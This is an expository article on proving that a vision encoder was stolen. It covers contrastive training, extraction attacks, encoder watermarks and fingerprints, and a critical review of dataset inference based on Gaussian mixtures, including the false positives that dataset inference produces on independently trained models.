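# Proving that a vision encoder was stolen: dataset inference and encoder watermarks

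## What has to be proved, and about which kind of copy

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a fixed-length list of numbers, called a representation, an embedding or a feature vector. Images with similar content get similar lists, so a fairly simple program can use them to search, sort or classify pictures. Google Cloud's *Multimodal embeddings API* returns 1,408 numbers per image unless the customer asks for fewer. Customers often use such numbers to train a downstream classifier, a smaller model that takes the encoder's output as input and does one job, such as telling traffic signs apart.

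Training a good encoder costs much more than copying one. An owner who suspects that a rival's product runs on a stolen encoder usually has to prove it without access to the rival's code. Researchers have proposed two main methods. The owner can look for traces of their private training data in the suspect encoder's behaviour, or train a secret mark into their own encoder beforehand and look for it in the suspect later. Whether either method works depends on how the suspect encoder was made and how much of it the owner can see.

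### How an encoder learns without labels

Older image models learned from pictures people had labelled by hand. Self-supervised learning needs no labels, so it can be used in fields such as histopathology and satellite imaging, where labels are scarce. The resulting encoders are also less tied to one task. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter encoder trained at Meta beat specialised systems at object detection and image segmentation with its own weights frozen.

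Contrastive learning is one common way to train such encoders. Much of the work on encoder theft uses SimCLR, the recipe of Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. Training takes a batch of N images and makes two altered views of each by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. The encoder turns all 2N views into representations. A small extra network, the projection head, then maps each representation to a shorter vector z. For two views i and j of the same image, the loss is

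$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors), the sum runs over every view in the batch except i, and τ is a constant, the temperature, that controls how heavily the closest wrong matches count. In words: take one view, compare it with all the others, and work out what share of the total similarity falls on its true partner. The loss is small when nearly all of it does. In a batch of 8,192 images, each view has one partner and 16,382 strangers. This is a version of the InfoNCE loss, which *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced as the penalty for failing to pick the one true sample out of a set. Some later methods, such as BYOL and SimSiam, do without the strangers and only pull partners together.

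After training, engineers discard the projection head and keep the encoder. Chen and colleagues added a linear classifier to their encoder and reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard photo dataset, matching a ResNet-50 trained with labels.

The loss depends only on the angles between vectors, so nothing ties a particular coordinate to a particular meaning. Two encoders trained independently on the same images can therefore produce vectors that do not match number for number, even if both support equally good classifiers.

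### Why owners sell access, and what a copy costs

OpenAI trained CLIP, its encoder for images and captions, on 400 million image–text pairs, using 592 graphics processors for 432 hours, according to *StolenEncoder* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2022). Meta trained its SEER encoder on a billion images, and *ArmSSL* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of training on that scale at more than $500,000 in cloud computing.

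An owner can earn this back by keeping the weights private and charging for queries. The customer sends images, receives vectors and trains a classifier on them. Google opened such a service in March 2026, and Choi and Duerig (2026) announced it in *Gemini Embedding 2*. Its vectors have 3,072 numbers by default. Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues (2026) report in the technical paper of the same name that its training also uses a contrastive loss, which treats the rest of the batch as non-matches. Liu and colleagues give a second reason for secrecy, the fear that a public encoder would help people make deepfakes.

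But a thief can still copy the encoder with an extraction attack, which means sending images to the service, storing the vectors that come back, and training a new network to return the same vectors. Liu and colleagues found a way to do this with few queries. A contrastive encoder returns nearly the same vector for an image and for an altered version of it, so the thief can pay for one vector and reuse it for many alterations. Their copy of CLIP took 53.9 hours on one graphics processor and used 113,000 images, less than 0.03% of the number CLIP was trained on. Four downstream classifiers built on the copy reached at least 93% of the accuracy of those built on CLIP. They also copied a commercial encoder from Clarifai for $16, while training and testing the same four classifiers through Clarifai's paid service cost $931.60.

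The saving is smaller for small encoders. *Can't Steal?* (2022) reports $58.68 and 20 hours to train one from scratch, against $11.83 and about 37 minutes to copy it. A copy can also be much less accurate than the original. Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues (2022), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*, used 200,000 queries to copy an encoder trained on 1.2 million ImageNet pictures. The copy was nearly as accurate as the original at sorting pictures of clothing, a simple task (90.5% against 91.9%), but much less accurate on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of small photographs (53.4% against 71.5%).

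### Five ways to arrive at a suspect

| How the suspect came about | What its maker had | Theft of the encoder? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct copy | The victim encoder's weights | Yes |
| Direct copy, then fine-tuned or pruned | The weights, which the thief altered afterwards | Yes |
| Extraction | The victim encoder's answers to queries | Yes |
| Training on the owner's data | The images, but neither weights nor answers | No, though it may be another kind of wrong |
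| Honest independent training | None of these | No |

Weights can leak through dishonest cloud providers, administrators who collude with the thief, or malware (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2022, *SSL-WM*). The thief may then continue training the encoder on new data (fine-tuning) or delete its smallest weights (pruning), either as an ordinary step in fitting it to a task or as a deliberate attempt to wipe out a watermark.

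A copy made by extraction may share no weights with the victim encoder and may even have a different architecture, so comparing weights would not reveal the copying. Researchers still treat it as theft because the copy gets its value from the victim's outputs. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls the copy a "substitute model", and others call it a surrogate.

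The hardest case is the fourth row of the table, where someone trains an encoder from scratch on the owner's data. If the pictures are private, he may have broken a contract or a licence. If they are public, as ImageNet is, he may have done nothing wrong. In both cases he has not taken the encoder. *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models* (Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues, 2022) counts an encoder as independent only if its maker had neither the private data nor any answers from the victim. It describes its signal as showing that a model derives from the data, whether by direct training or by theft. That is reasonable to want to know, but it is a different question from whether the encoder was stolen. Jiang and colleagues raise this objection to a related method for protecting datasets, because the gap it measures appears in every model trained on the protected data and so cannot establish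 that anyone stole an encoder.

The choice of innocent encoders for comparison also matters. *CREDIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines an independent model as one that another owner trained from scratch on unrelated datasets, which is the easy case. It is harder to clear an encoder that a rival trained on the same public images with the same algorithm, and that turned out similar to the victim encoder. A sound test still has to clear it, because the rival never used the victim encoder.

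### Why tests made for classifiers do not carry over

Most ownership tests for classifiers, which predate those for encoders, depend on labels. In a typical classifier watermark, the owner adds a secret pattern, called a trigger, to some images and trains the model to give them all a chosen label. To test a suspect model, the owner submits images with the trigger and counts how often that label comes back. An encoder outputs vectors instead of labels. Lv and colleagues explain that the owner can shape only these vectors, while somebody else later trains the classifier for a task the owner cannot foresee. If that task is recognizing traffic signs, a watermark meant to produce the label "cat" fails because the classifier has no such label.

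Dataset inference, which Maini and colleagues proposed for classifiers in 2021, runs into a similar obstacle. It relies on the observation that training examples tend to lie further than unseen examples from the decision boundary, the line where a classifier's answer switches from one class to another. Encoders have no such boundaries, so in their paper on extraction, Dziedzic and colleagues compared loss values on private and public images instead. The signal was much weaker than for classifiers. They suspect that encoders overfit less because their training alters the images more heavily.

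One older defence, proof of learning, does carry over. The owner saves intermediate versions of the weights during training and later presents them as a record. This record documents the owner's training but does not identify a stolen model. Dziedzic and colleagues note in their dataset-inference paper that keeping and checking it also takes a lot of storage and computation.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

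A watermark is a secret behaviour that owners train into an encoder so they can recognise the encoder later. A fingerprint is an identifying trait that an encoder has without anyone adding it. Dataset inference is a fingerprinting method because it uses the traces that ordinary training leaves in the encoder.

An owner cannot add a watermark to a model that has already been released or leaked, as *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) points out. A fingerprint can be made after release, but nobody designed it to be unique. According to *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026), how to make a fingerprint that survives changes to the model and never matches an independent one is an open question. Lv and colleagues found another weakness in one fingerprinting method. The thief can run the same procedure as the owner,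 so a match shows that two models are related but not which came first.

Terminology varies between papers. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) uses "model fingerprinting" for both approaches, and *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (2026) calls watermarking "invasive fingerprinting".

### The form of a test

Most of the methods end in a statistical test. The verifier picks a quantity that ought to differ between a copy and an innocent encoder and measures it on many images. The null hypothesis is that there is no difference. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. If the p-value falls below a threshold fixed in advance, usually 0.05, the verifier rejects the null hypothesis. The effect size separately measures the size of the difference.

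A small effect can have a very small p-value, because for a given effect size the p-value shrinks as the number of images grows. In an experiment with a watermark based on image rotation, Dziedzic and colleagues report an effect size of 0.06 and a p-value of about 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹. Some methods therefore require a minimum effect. The test in *ArmSSL* counts a shift in the suspect's confidence only if it exceeds a set margin, which is 0.15 in some of the experiments.

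In the dataset inference of Dziedzic and colleagues, the null hypothesis is that the encoder's representations of the private images score no higher, on a statistical model of its training data, than its representations of unseen images. A low p-value is evidence that they do score higher. Concluding that the encoder was stolen also requires assuming that no encoder that wasn't stolen would show the same difference, but one that somebody trained on the same images may well show it.

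A false positive is an independent encoder that the test flags as stolen, and a false negative is a copy that it misses. The false-positive rate is the share of independent encoders flagged, whereas a p-value accounts only for chance in the sample of images used to test one encoder. A threshold of 0.05 therefore does not guarantee that at most one independent encoder in twenty gets flagged. Where a method uses a cut-off score, a stricter cut-off reduces false positives but misses more copies. Shen and colleagues measure mutual information, roughly how much one encoder's vectors reveal about the other's, and derive upper limits on both error probabilities that shrink exponentially as the verifier adds images. The limit on missed copies also depends on how far the copy's score lies above the cut-off, and is weak for copies close to it.

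If the p-value stays above the threshold, Dziedzic and colleagues rightly call the result inconclusive, because a stolen encoder can also produce it. The verifier may have used too few images, the thief may have weakened the trace, or the copy may be poor. In their experiments, the evidence of theft grew stronger as the quality of the stolen encoder rose.

### What the verifier can see

With full access, the verifier has the suspect's weights and can compute anything from them. Dziedzic and colleagues assume full access for their dataset inference, in which an arbitrator, such as a law enforcement agency, has the owner's training data and all the encoders in the dispute. Few suspects would agree to give this access outside such a proceeding.

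With representation access, which is narrower, the verifier can only send images to the suspect and read the vectors. This is possible when a thief resells the encoder as a service. The verifier can then compare the suspect's vectors with the victim's on the same images. Extraction trains the copy to match the victim's vectors, and Dziedzic and colleagues found that cosine similarity clearly separates copies from independent encoders, as long as the thief returns the vectors unchanged. But the thief can shuffle the order of the numbers or apply a linear transformation, and customers would hardly notice, since they train their classifiers on whatever vectors they receive.

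With prediction access, the verifier sees only the labels or class probabilities from a downstream classifier. A thief who sells only this access hides the encoder's vectors. A typical SimCLR encoder outputs 2,048 numbers per image, while a ten-class classifier returns ten probabilities or a single label. The thief also hides whether he fine-tuned the encoder. Fine-tuning can distort the encoder's representations and weaken a watermark. Because the thief chooses the task, the owner's test images may contain nothing the classifier was built to recognise. Jiang and colleagues consider this case much harder than the resale of vectors, and Lv and colleagues treat it as the typical one.

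Any route of copying can be combined with any level of access to the suspect model. Dziedzic and colleagues designed their dataset inference for extraction, assuming the arbitrator has full access. Lv and colleagues designed SSL-WM for stolen weights behind a classifier. A thief who copies by query and then sells only predictions fits neither method's assumptions. Jiang and colleagues observe that the existing watermarks against extraction need the suspect's vectors, which this thief never reveals.

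## Dataset inference from the density of an encoder's outputs (2022)

Dataset inference was first developed for classifiers. In *Dataset Inference*, Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021) reasoned that a stolen classifier, however the thief made it, retains some information about the owner's training images, so those images should lie further from its decision boundaries than unseen ones. The verifier can estimate that distance by moving an image step by step in a random direction until the predicted label changes. Thirty such walks give thirty distances per image, which a small network turns into one score. A t-test then compares the scores of private and public images. The gap is tiny for any one image. In a simplified model with 50,000 training images, Maini and colleagues calculate that guesses about whether a single image was in the training set would be right 52.6% of the time, while a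 verdict based on the whole set would almost never be wrong. In most of their experiments, the owner had to reveal fewer than 50 private images to show theft at the 1% significance level.

Encoders have no decision boundaries, and their loss values had given too weak a signal, so Dziedzic and colleagues based dataset inference on how an encoder's representations are distributed. An encoder overfits slightly to its training images, so their representations should be distributed a little differently from those of unseen images. The method measures that difference.

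### The test, step by step

1. The verifier divides the owner's private training images into two parts with no image in common, one for fitting and one for scoring.
2. The verifier runs the fitting part through the suspect encoder and fits a statistical model, a Gaussian mixture, to the vectors that come out.
3. The verifier runs the scoring part and a set of unseen test images through the same encoder. For each vector, the mixture gives a log-likelihood, a number that is higher where the fitted cloud is denser.
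4. A one-sided t-test checks whether the private images score higher on average than the unseen ones. If p falls below 0.05, the verifier declares the encoder stolen.

The division in step 1 matters because a mixture always fits its own data best, so almost any encoder would look stolen if the verifier scored the images used to fit the mixture. The scoring part and the test images are both new to the mixture, so a gap between their scores must come from the encoder or from a difference between the two sets of images.

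Each suspect encoder gets its own mixture, and the calculation doesn't use the victim encoder, so it doesn't matter if two encoders use their coordinates in unrelated ways.

The method also has to work on a copy made by extraction, whose maker may never have had any of the private images. Dziedzic and colleagues argue that such a copy picks up how the victim encoder behaves on its own training data. They support this with experiments but offer no proof.

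### Gaussian mixtures

A Gaussian is the familiar bell curve, extended here to many dimensions. It has a mean, which marks its centre, and a covariance matrix, which describes how far it spreads in each direction and how the coordinates vary together. A mixture adds up several of them:

$$p(h) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

Here h is a representation, K is the number of components, and component k has weight π_k, mean μ_k and covariance Σ_k. The weights add up to one. Fitting the mixture means choosing weights, means and covariances that make the observed vectors as probable as possible. Dziedzic and colleagues chose a mixture because, with enough components, it can approximate any smooth density as closely as one likes.

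Dziedzic and colleagues used 10 components for two sets of small images, CIFAR10 and SVHN, and 50 for ImageNet, and found that more components generally improved detection. A full covariance matrix for a vector of 2,048 numbers has about 2.1 million free entries, so with 50 components, about 105 million entries would have to be estimated from 100,000 images. A diagonal matrix needs only 2,048 entries per component but ignores how coordinates vary together. They used diagonal matrices for ImageNet and full ones for the other two datasets, whose encoders return 512 numbers. In describing the method, however, they mention only diagonal matrices, as a guard against overfitting. Before fitting, they scaled every vector to length one, and for ImageNet they also standardised each coordinate.

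They tuned these settings on the victim encoder and on an encoder with random weights, presumably to tell the two apart. The victims' very small p-values may be partly due to that tuning. They did not tune on the copies, so the copies' results are more informative.

### An invented example

Suppose a suspect encoder returns one number per image and the private images show cats and dogs. In the fitting part, the cats cluster around 0 and the dogs around 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. The fitted mixture has two components of equal weight. An image whose number is a distance d from the nearer centre has a log-likelihood of about −1.61 − d²/2. A cat at 0.5 scores −1.74, and a less typical cat at 2 scores −3.61.

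The verifier now scores 1,000 private images from the other part and 1,000 unseen ones. The private images average −2.11 and the unseen ones −2.21, because unseen cat images land slightly further from the centre of the cat cluster. Both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, so the standard error of the difference is 0.036. This gives a t of 0.10/0.036, or about 2.8, and a p of about 0.003, so the verifier declares the encoder stolen.

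With only 100 images in each set, the same gap of 0.10 gives t = 0.88 and p = 0.19, which is inconclusive. An encoder that was not stolen, with a gap of 0.01 and 1,000 images in each set, gives p = 0.39.

But if the private photographs were taken by day and the test photographs at night, even an encoder that wasn't stolen would place the night photographs further from the clusters, and the test would wrongly flag it as stolen.

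### The arbitrator and the split of the data

To avoid such differences, the private and unseen images must come from the same distribution. Standard datasets do not guarantee this, even when their makers meant to split the training and test images randomly. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) found that in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. A statistical test distinguished the two groups with a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

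Dziedzic and colleagues consider the official split of SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, unsuitable for the same reason. They merged its training and test images and randomly split them again, using 80% for training and 20% for testing, before they trained the victim.

Their protocol makes this a general rule. The arbitrator pools the owner's images and splits them at random into a training set for the encoder and a private validation set. The ownership test later uses the whole validation set and an equal number of training images.

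For dataset inference, the owner must set aside a random sample of the data before training the encoder. An owner who did not do so has no suitable unseen images, and pooling and re-splitting the data afterwards does not help, because the encoder has already seen most of the pool. Dziedzic and colleagues say dataset inference has an advantage over watermarks because it needs no retraining, but this is true only for an owner who set aside a sample.

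The arbitrator also keeps the owner's private images from the suspect. The calculation uses only vectors, so representation access would be enough to run it, but the owner would then have to send many of those images to the suspect's service. The ImageNet experiments used 200,000 training images, half for fitting and half for scoring, whereas Maini and colleagues had needed a few dozen.

### What the experiments found

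The victims were three encoders, trained on CIFAR10, SVHN and ImageNet respectively. All three datasets are public and only stood in for private data. The ImageNet victim was a released SimSiam encoder, and Dziedzic and colleagues trained the other two with SimCLR. They copied each victim by querying it with images from several datasets, using up to 50,000 queries against the CIFAR10 and SVHN victims and up to 250,000 against the ImageNet one. They trained the copies with a contrastive loss whose matching pairs were the victim's and the copy's vectors for the same image. For comparison, they used independent encoders trained on other datasets. Each p-value below is an average over three trials.

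| Victim's training data | Victim itself | Copies, by source of the query images | Independent encoders, by training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 5.61 × 10⁻⁸² | SVHN 0.0397; STL10 0.0104; ImageNet 0.00634; CIFAR10 8.73 × 10⁻⁷ | CIFAR100 0.367; SVHN 0.296 |
| SVHN | 2.75 × 10⁻¹²⁵ | ImageNet 0.00981; CIFAR10 2.38 × 10⁻⁴; STL10 1.23 × 10⁻⁵; SVHN 6.35 × 10⁻⁴¹ | CIFAR100 0.621; CIFAR10 0.482 |
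| ImageNet | 6.23 × 10⁻¹⁴ | SVHN 3.33 × 10⁻⁴; CIFAR10 1.47 × 10⁻⁴; STL10 1.09 × 10⁻⁴; ImageNet 3.14 × 10⁻⁵ | CIFAR100 0.0753; SVHN 0.542 |

At the 0.05 threshold, the test flags all twelve copies and none of the independent encoders. A copy with unaltered weights behaves exactly like the victim, so the victims' own p-values show how easily the test would catch one.

The evidence is much weaker for extracted copies than for the victim itself. The CIFAR10 victim has a p-value of 5.61 × 10⁻⁸², but a copy made by sending it pictures of house numbers only just counts as stolen, at 0.0397. For all three victims, the copies made with images from the victim's own training set were the easiest to detect. The gap between stolen and independent encoders is also small, since the lowest p-value for an independent encoder is 0.0753, less than twice the highest for a copy. A stricter threshold of 0.01 would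 miss two of the twelve copies.

Later retests found far weaker detection than these 2022 results. *Dataset Ownership Verification in Contrastive Pre-trained Models* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method detected 20% and 30% of the guilty encoders on its two main datasets. *Dataset Ownership Verification for Pre-trained Masked Models* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2025), which covers encoders that learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, reports that it detected none.

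### Disguised outputs and further training

Dziedzic and colleagues tested three ways for a thief to disguise the vectors it returns: shuffling the order of the numbers, padding the vector with zeros, and applying a linear transformation such as scaling or adding a constant. They tried each on a copy of every victim, and none hid the theft. The p-value for the copy of the CIFAR10 victim was 8.73 × 10⁻⁷ without a disguise and between 6.81 × 10⁻⁷ and 3.44 × 10⁻⁶ with one. The evidence became weaker for the copies of the other two victims, where the highest p-value was 0.00845.

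This is expected, because the verifier fits the mixture to the disguised vectors themselves, so a fixed reordering of the coordinates doesn't matter. The verifier also sets every vector to length one, which removes any scaling. A transformation that blends all the coordinates might do more damage where the mixture has diagonal covariances, which ignore how coordinates vary together.

Further training is a more serious problem. In an appendix, Dziedzic and colleagues took a copy of the SVHN victim and continued to train it with an ordinary contrastive loss on 50,000 CIFAR10 images:

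| Epochs of further training | p-value |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5.28 × 10⁻¹² |
| 10 | 8.73 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 25 | 0.681 |
| 50 | 0.173 |
| 100 | 0.853 |

The trace was gone after 25 epochs (passes through the training images), a quarter of the number used to train the copies. The thief needs only public images for this, and no further queries. The appendix does not report the encoder's accuracy afterwards, so the encoder may have lost some of its value too. Maini and colleagues had found that their test for classifiers still worked after fine-tuning, but they fine-tuned for only five epochs, and the encoder test also still works after five. They also regard some fading as acceptable, because further training adds to the thief's work. That argument is weaker when the extra work is 25 epochs on small images. Dziedzic and colleagues did not test pruning.

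### Two scores for the likeness of encoders

Dziedzic and colleagues also measured how closely each copy resembles its victim, to distinguish a weak test from a poor copy. Researchers usually do this by training a downstream classifier on each encoder and comparing the classifiers' accuracy, but the result depends on the task. Dziedzic and colleagues proposed two scores computed directly from the encoders' output vectors for 20,000 of the victim's training images, after centring the vectors and scaling them to length one.

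The cosine score takes the victim's vector and the suspect's vector for the same image, computes the absolute value of their cosine similarity, and averages this over all images. It suits extraction because a thief's training raises this very quantity. For two vectors a and b of length one,

$$\lVert a-b\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,\mathrm{sim}(a,b)$$

so a thief who trains the copy to reduce the distance to the victim's vectors also raises the cosine. Contrastive losses raise it directly. The copies scored between 0.39 and 0.95, and no independent encoder in the main comparison scored above 0.009.

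Shuffling lowered the score for the copy of the SVHN victim from 0.69 to 0.003, below the scores for both independent encoders. Padding had much the same effect, while scaling left the score unchanged. Some statistical measures of similarity tolerate such rearrangements, including canonical correlation analysis, which looks for matching combinations of coordinates. Dziedzic and colleagues did not use these measures because they considered them too general and complex, and noted that they sometimes disagree with one another.

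The other score estimates mutual information:

$$I(f_v, f_s) = H(f_v) + H(f_s) - H(f_v, f_s)$$

H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of vectors is, f_v is the victim and f_s the suspect. For the joint entropy, the verifier joins the two vectors for each image end to end. If the suspect's vectors follow from the victim's, joining them adds little spread, the last term stays small, and the mutual information is high. The estimate of entropy comes from the distance R_k between each vector and its nearest neighbour:

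$$H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\left[(N-1)\,R_k^{\,d}\right] + \log B_d + \gamma$$

where N is the number of images, d the length of the vectors, B_d the volume of a ball of radius one in d dimensions, and γ a constant of about 0.577. Finally, the verifier rescales the result so that an encoder with random weights scores 0 and the victim compared with itself scores 1.

Shuffling the coordinates doesn't change the distances between vectors, so it doesn't affect this score. However, independent encoders can also score very high. Against the SVHN victim, the two independent encoders in the main comparison both scored 0.90, while the undisguised copies scored from 0.94 to 0.96. Against the CIFAR10 victim, the independent encoders scored 0.63 and 0.12, and the copies scored from 0.73 to 0.89. A cut-off that suits CIFAR10 would therefore wrongly flag both independent encoders in the SVHN comparison.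 A copy can even score lower than an independent encoder. One copy of the ImageNet victim, made with 20,000 SVHN queries, scored 0.79, while an independent encoder scored 0.81. Dziedzic and colleagues attribute the independent encoders' high scores to the approximation in the estimate.

Both scores compare the suspect with the victim encoder, whereas dataset inference measures only how the suspect encodes the private images. The cosine score may therefore have an advantage when a rival has trained an encoder from scratch on the same images. That encoder would probably have unrelated coordinates and a score near zero, although Dziedzic and colleagues did not test this. A thief who shuffles the output coordinates would also get a low score, so a low score does not prove that an encoder wasn't stolen.

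### How steady the p-values are

Dziedzic and colleagues conclude that detection improves with the number of queries, and that 50,000 to 100,000 queries are enough to expose a copy of the ImageNet victim. The broad trend is there. With SVHN images as queries, the p-value fell from 0.123 at 5,000 queries to 0.000333 at 250,000. With CIFAR10 images it jumped about:

| CIFAR10 queries to the ImageNet victim | Cosine score of the copy | p-value |
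|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.21 | 0.0888 |
| 5,000 | 0.28 | 0.0712 |
| 7,000 | 0.31 | 0.823 |
| 8,000 | 0.29 | 0.414 |
| 9,000 | 0.36 | 0.00341 |
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 8.51 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 30,000 | 0.40 | 0.0923 |
| 40,000 | 0.41 | 0.0732 |
| 50,000 | 0.43 | 1.47 × 10⁻⁴ |

The cosine score rises fairly evenly, but the p-value does not change as steadily. The p-value for 10,000 queries is hard to believe because it is smaller than that of the ImageNet victim, which trained on the private images directly, and because a copy made with three times as many queries was not detected. It may be a misprint or the result of an unstable run.

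Across all four sources of query images, the test flagged 14 of the 36 copies in the series against the ImageNet victim. Many of the others were too poor to be worth selling, but the test can also fail to flag a useful copy. When the thief sent 9,000 CIFAR10 images to the SVHN victim, the test on the resulting copy was inconclusive (p = 0.0623). Classifiers built on this copy did at least as well as those built on the victim in two of three tasks (59.9% against 57.5% on CIFAR10, and 50.8% against 50.6% on STL10) and worse on the third, reading house numbers (71.5% against 80.5%).

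The main results and the appendix also disagree. For the copy of the SVHN victim made with 50,000 CIFAR10 queries, the p-value is 2.38 × 10⁻⁴ in the main results and 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁷ in the appendix. Both give this copy the same two similarity scores, 0.94 and 0.69, so it appears to be the same encoder. All the other p-values reported in both places for the SVHN victim differ too. The CIFAR10 victim has a p-value of 5.61 × 10⁻⁸² in one and 1.37 × 10⁻¹⁶ in the other, though the p-values of its copies agree. The paper doesn't explain these differences, which could come from using different numbers of test images. None of them would change a verdict at the 0.05 threshold, but an arbitrator could not use the size of such a p-value to measure the strength of the evidence.

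Averaging p-values over the three trials adds to the uncertainty. If two trials give p-values close to zero and the third gives 0.1, the average is 0.033, which hides the inconclusive trial. Some averages also seem inconsistent with the average differences reported with them. In a one-sided test, p should be above 0.5 whenever the private images score lower than the unseen ones. For the CIFAR100 encoder tested against the CIFAR10 victim, the average difference is negative (−0.37), but the average p-value is 0.367. Averaging can produce this mismatch only if the three trials differed substantially.

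### How few innocent encoders there were

The claim that the method does not flag independently trained encoders as stolen rests on tests of two such encoders per victim. The appendix adds one more, trained on STL10, for each of the CIFAR10 and SVHN victims, with p-values of 0.521 and 0.462. None of the eight tests produced a false positive. Even if the eight were a random sample of independent encoders, this result would be compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 31% at 95% confidence.

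The independent encoders were not a random sample, and there were fewer than eight of them. The same CIFAR100 encoder was compared with both of the smaller victims. Judging by their identical accuracy figures, the CIFAR10 and SVHN victims also served as each other's independent encoders, and the STL10 encoder was used twice.

More importantly, every independent encoder in the experiments was trained on a different dataset than the victim's. An encoder trained on house numbers should not treat one random half of a collection of animals and vehicles differently from the other, so it is the easiest kind of suspect to clear. A more realistic defendant would be a competitor in the same business, with its own pictures of the same kind of thing. Dziedzic and colleagues acknowledge that the test might wrongly flag an independent encoder, but they did not try one trained on new images from the victim's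 own distribution. *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (2022) found that the version for classifiers produces false positives in that case.

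## Two halves of one dataset: how dataset inference accuses innocent models

Maini and colleagues intended dataset inference to clear a competitor that trained a model on its own images of the same kind of thing. Their definition requires a false-positive rate below a preset level, and they aimed to identify which dataset a model learned from even when the candidate datasets share a distribution. Two other groups tested that case with classifiers, and both found that dataset inference flagged innocent models as stolen.

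### The detector in the classifier version

Unlike the encoder version, the classifier version uses a detector, a small network that turns an image's distances from a model's decision boundaries into a score. The owner first trains the detector to tell private images from public ones using distances measured on the owner's own model. The verifier later applies it to distances measured on the suspect model.

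In *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, Szyller, Zhang and colleagues examined Blind Walk, the variant that alters an image step by step until the label changes. It needs only the suspect model's predicted labels, but measuring 100 images can take 30,000 queries.

### A flaw in the original check

Szyller and colleagues found a problem in how Maini and colleagues checked for false positives. For CIFAR10, the private data were the 50,000 official training images and the public data were the 10,000 test images. Maini and colleagues trained their innocent model on the test images, which they had also used to train the detector. Szyller and colleagues argue that this probably made the method look better than it is.

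Training the innocent model on the public images also made it unusually easy to clear. Such a model should keep those images far from its boundaries and the unfamiliar private images somewhat closer, which is the reverse of the pattern the test is meant to detect. A real competitor would normally have trained on neither set.

### The half-split experiment

Szyller and colleagues therefore split the CIFAR10 training images at random into two halves of 25,000. One half served as the owner's private data, and they used it to train the victim model and a new detector. They trained an innocent model on the other half. The test images remained the public set. They did the same with CIFAR100, ran everything five times, and changed only the data splits in the official code. Each test revealed only ten private images.

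| Model | CIFAR10: accuracy | Score gap | p-value | CIFAR100: accuracy | Score gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 87% | 1.62 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 65% | 1.80 | 10⁻³⁰ |
| Innocent, trained on the other half | 87% | 1.14 | 10⁻⁸ | 66% | 0.32 | 10⁻² |
| Innocent, trained on the public images | 64% | −0.29 | 0.46 | 51% | −0.37 | 0.67 |

The score gap is the average score of the private images minus that of the public ones. On CIFAR10, dataset inference accuses the innocent model trained on the other half by a wide margin, although that model never saw any private images. The CIFAR100 result is much less clear. The p-value is about 0.01 with a standard deviation of the same size, so a verifier using a 1% threshold might have cleared the model in some runs.

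When Szyller and colleagues revealed more private images, up to 100, the evidence grew stronger against both the victim and the innocent model. An unlucky choice of ten images cannot explain the false positive, because a gap produced by chance would shrink as the sample grew. The t-test checks only whether the average gap is above zero. It is above zero for this innocent model, so adding images strengthens the evidence for the wrong verdict.

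Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) had already reported a similar result in *Defending against Model Stealing via Verifying Embedded External Features*. They also split CIFAR10's training images in half, but they trained a different network design on each half, a ResNet on one and a VGG on the other. Dataset inference flagged the ResNet as stolen from the VGG (p = 10⁻⁷) and the VGG as stolen from the ResNet (p = 10⁻⁵). It also flagged a VGG trained on a noisy version of its half (p = 10⁻⁴). Li and colleagues think the evidence was weaker there because the noise made the two halves less alike. They were promoting a rival method, a watermark made by changing the artistic style of some training images, but Szyller and colleagues reached the same conclusion without proposing a replacement.

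### Why the innocent model gets flagged

*MOVE* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), the longer version of that paper, attributes the errors to models learning similar features from similar data. This explains why the innocent model resembles the victim, but not why it treats private and public images differently. The innocent model in the half-split experiment was trained on neither group. If both groups were random samples from one collection, they should on average lie equally far from its decision boundaries.

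So the gap must have another source. CIFAR10's official training and test images may differ slightly, as MNIST's do. Or the detector may have learned quirks of particular images. An unmistakable picture of a truck probably lies far from the decision boundary in any good classifier, so a detector that had memorised such pictures as private could give them high scores on an innocent model too. This could happen only if the verifier reused images from the detector's training. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. Drawing the public images from the same random split as the two halves would have tested the first explanation.

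Szyller and colleagues tried two changes to the detector. When they added 10,000 images from the innocent party's half to the public images used to train it, the innocent model's p-value was about 10⁻¹¹. With four layers in the detector instead of two, the p-value was about 10⁻⁷. Neither change cleared the innocent model, and they call finding a robust fix an open problem.

### The argument from a linear model

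Maini and colleagues supported their method with a proof for a very simple linear classifier, and Szyller and colleagues reworked that proof. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, a signal that depends on the label, and D numbers of pure noise with variance σ². The classifier's weights all start at zero. Training goes through the m examples once, adding each example times its label to the weights.

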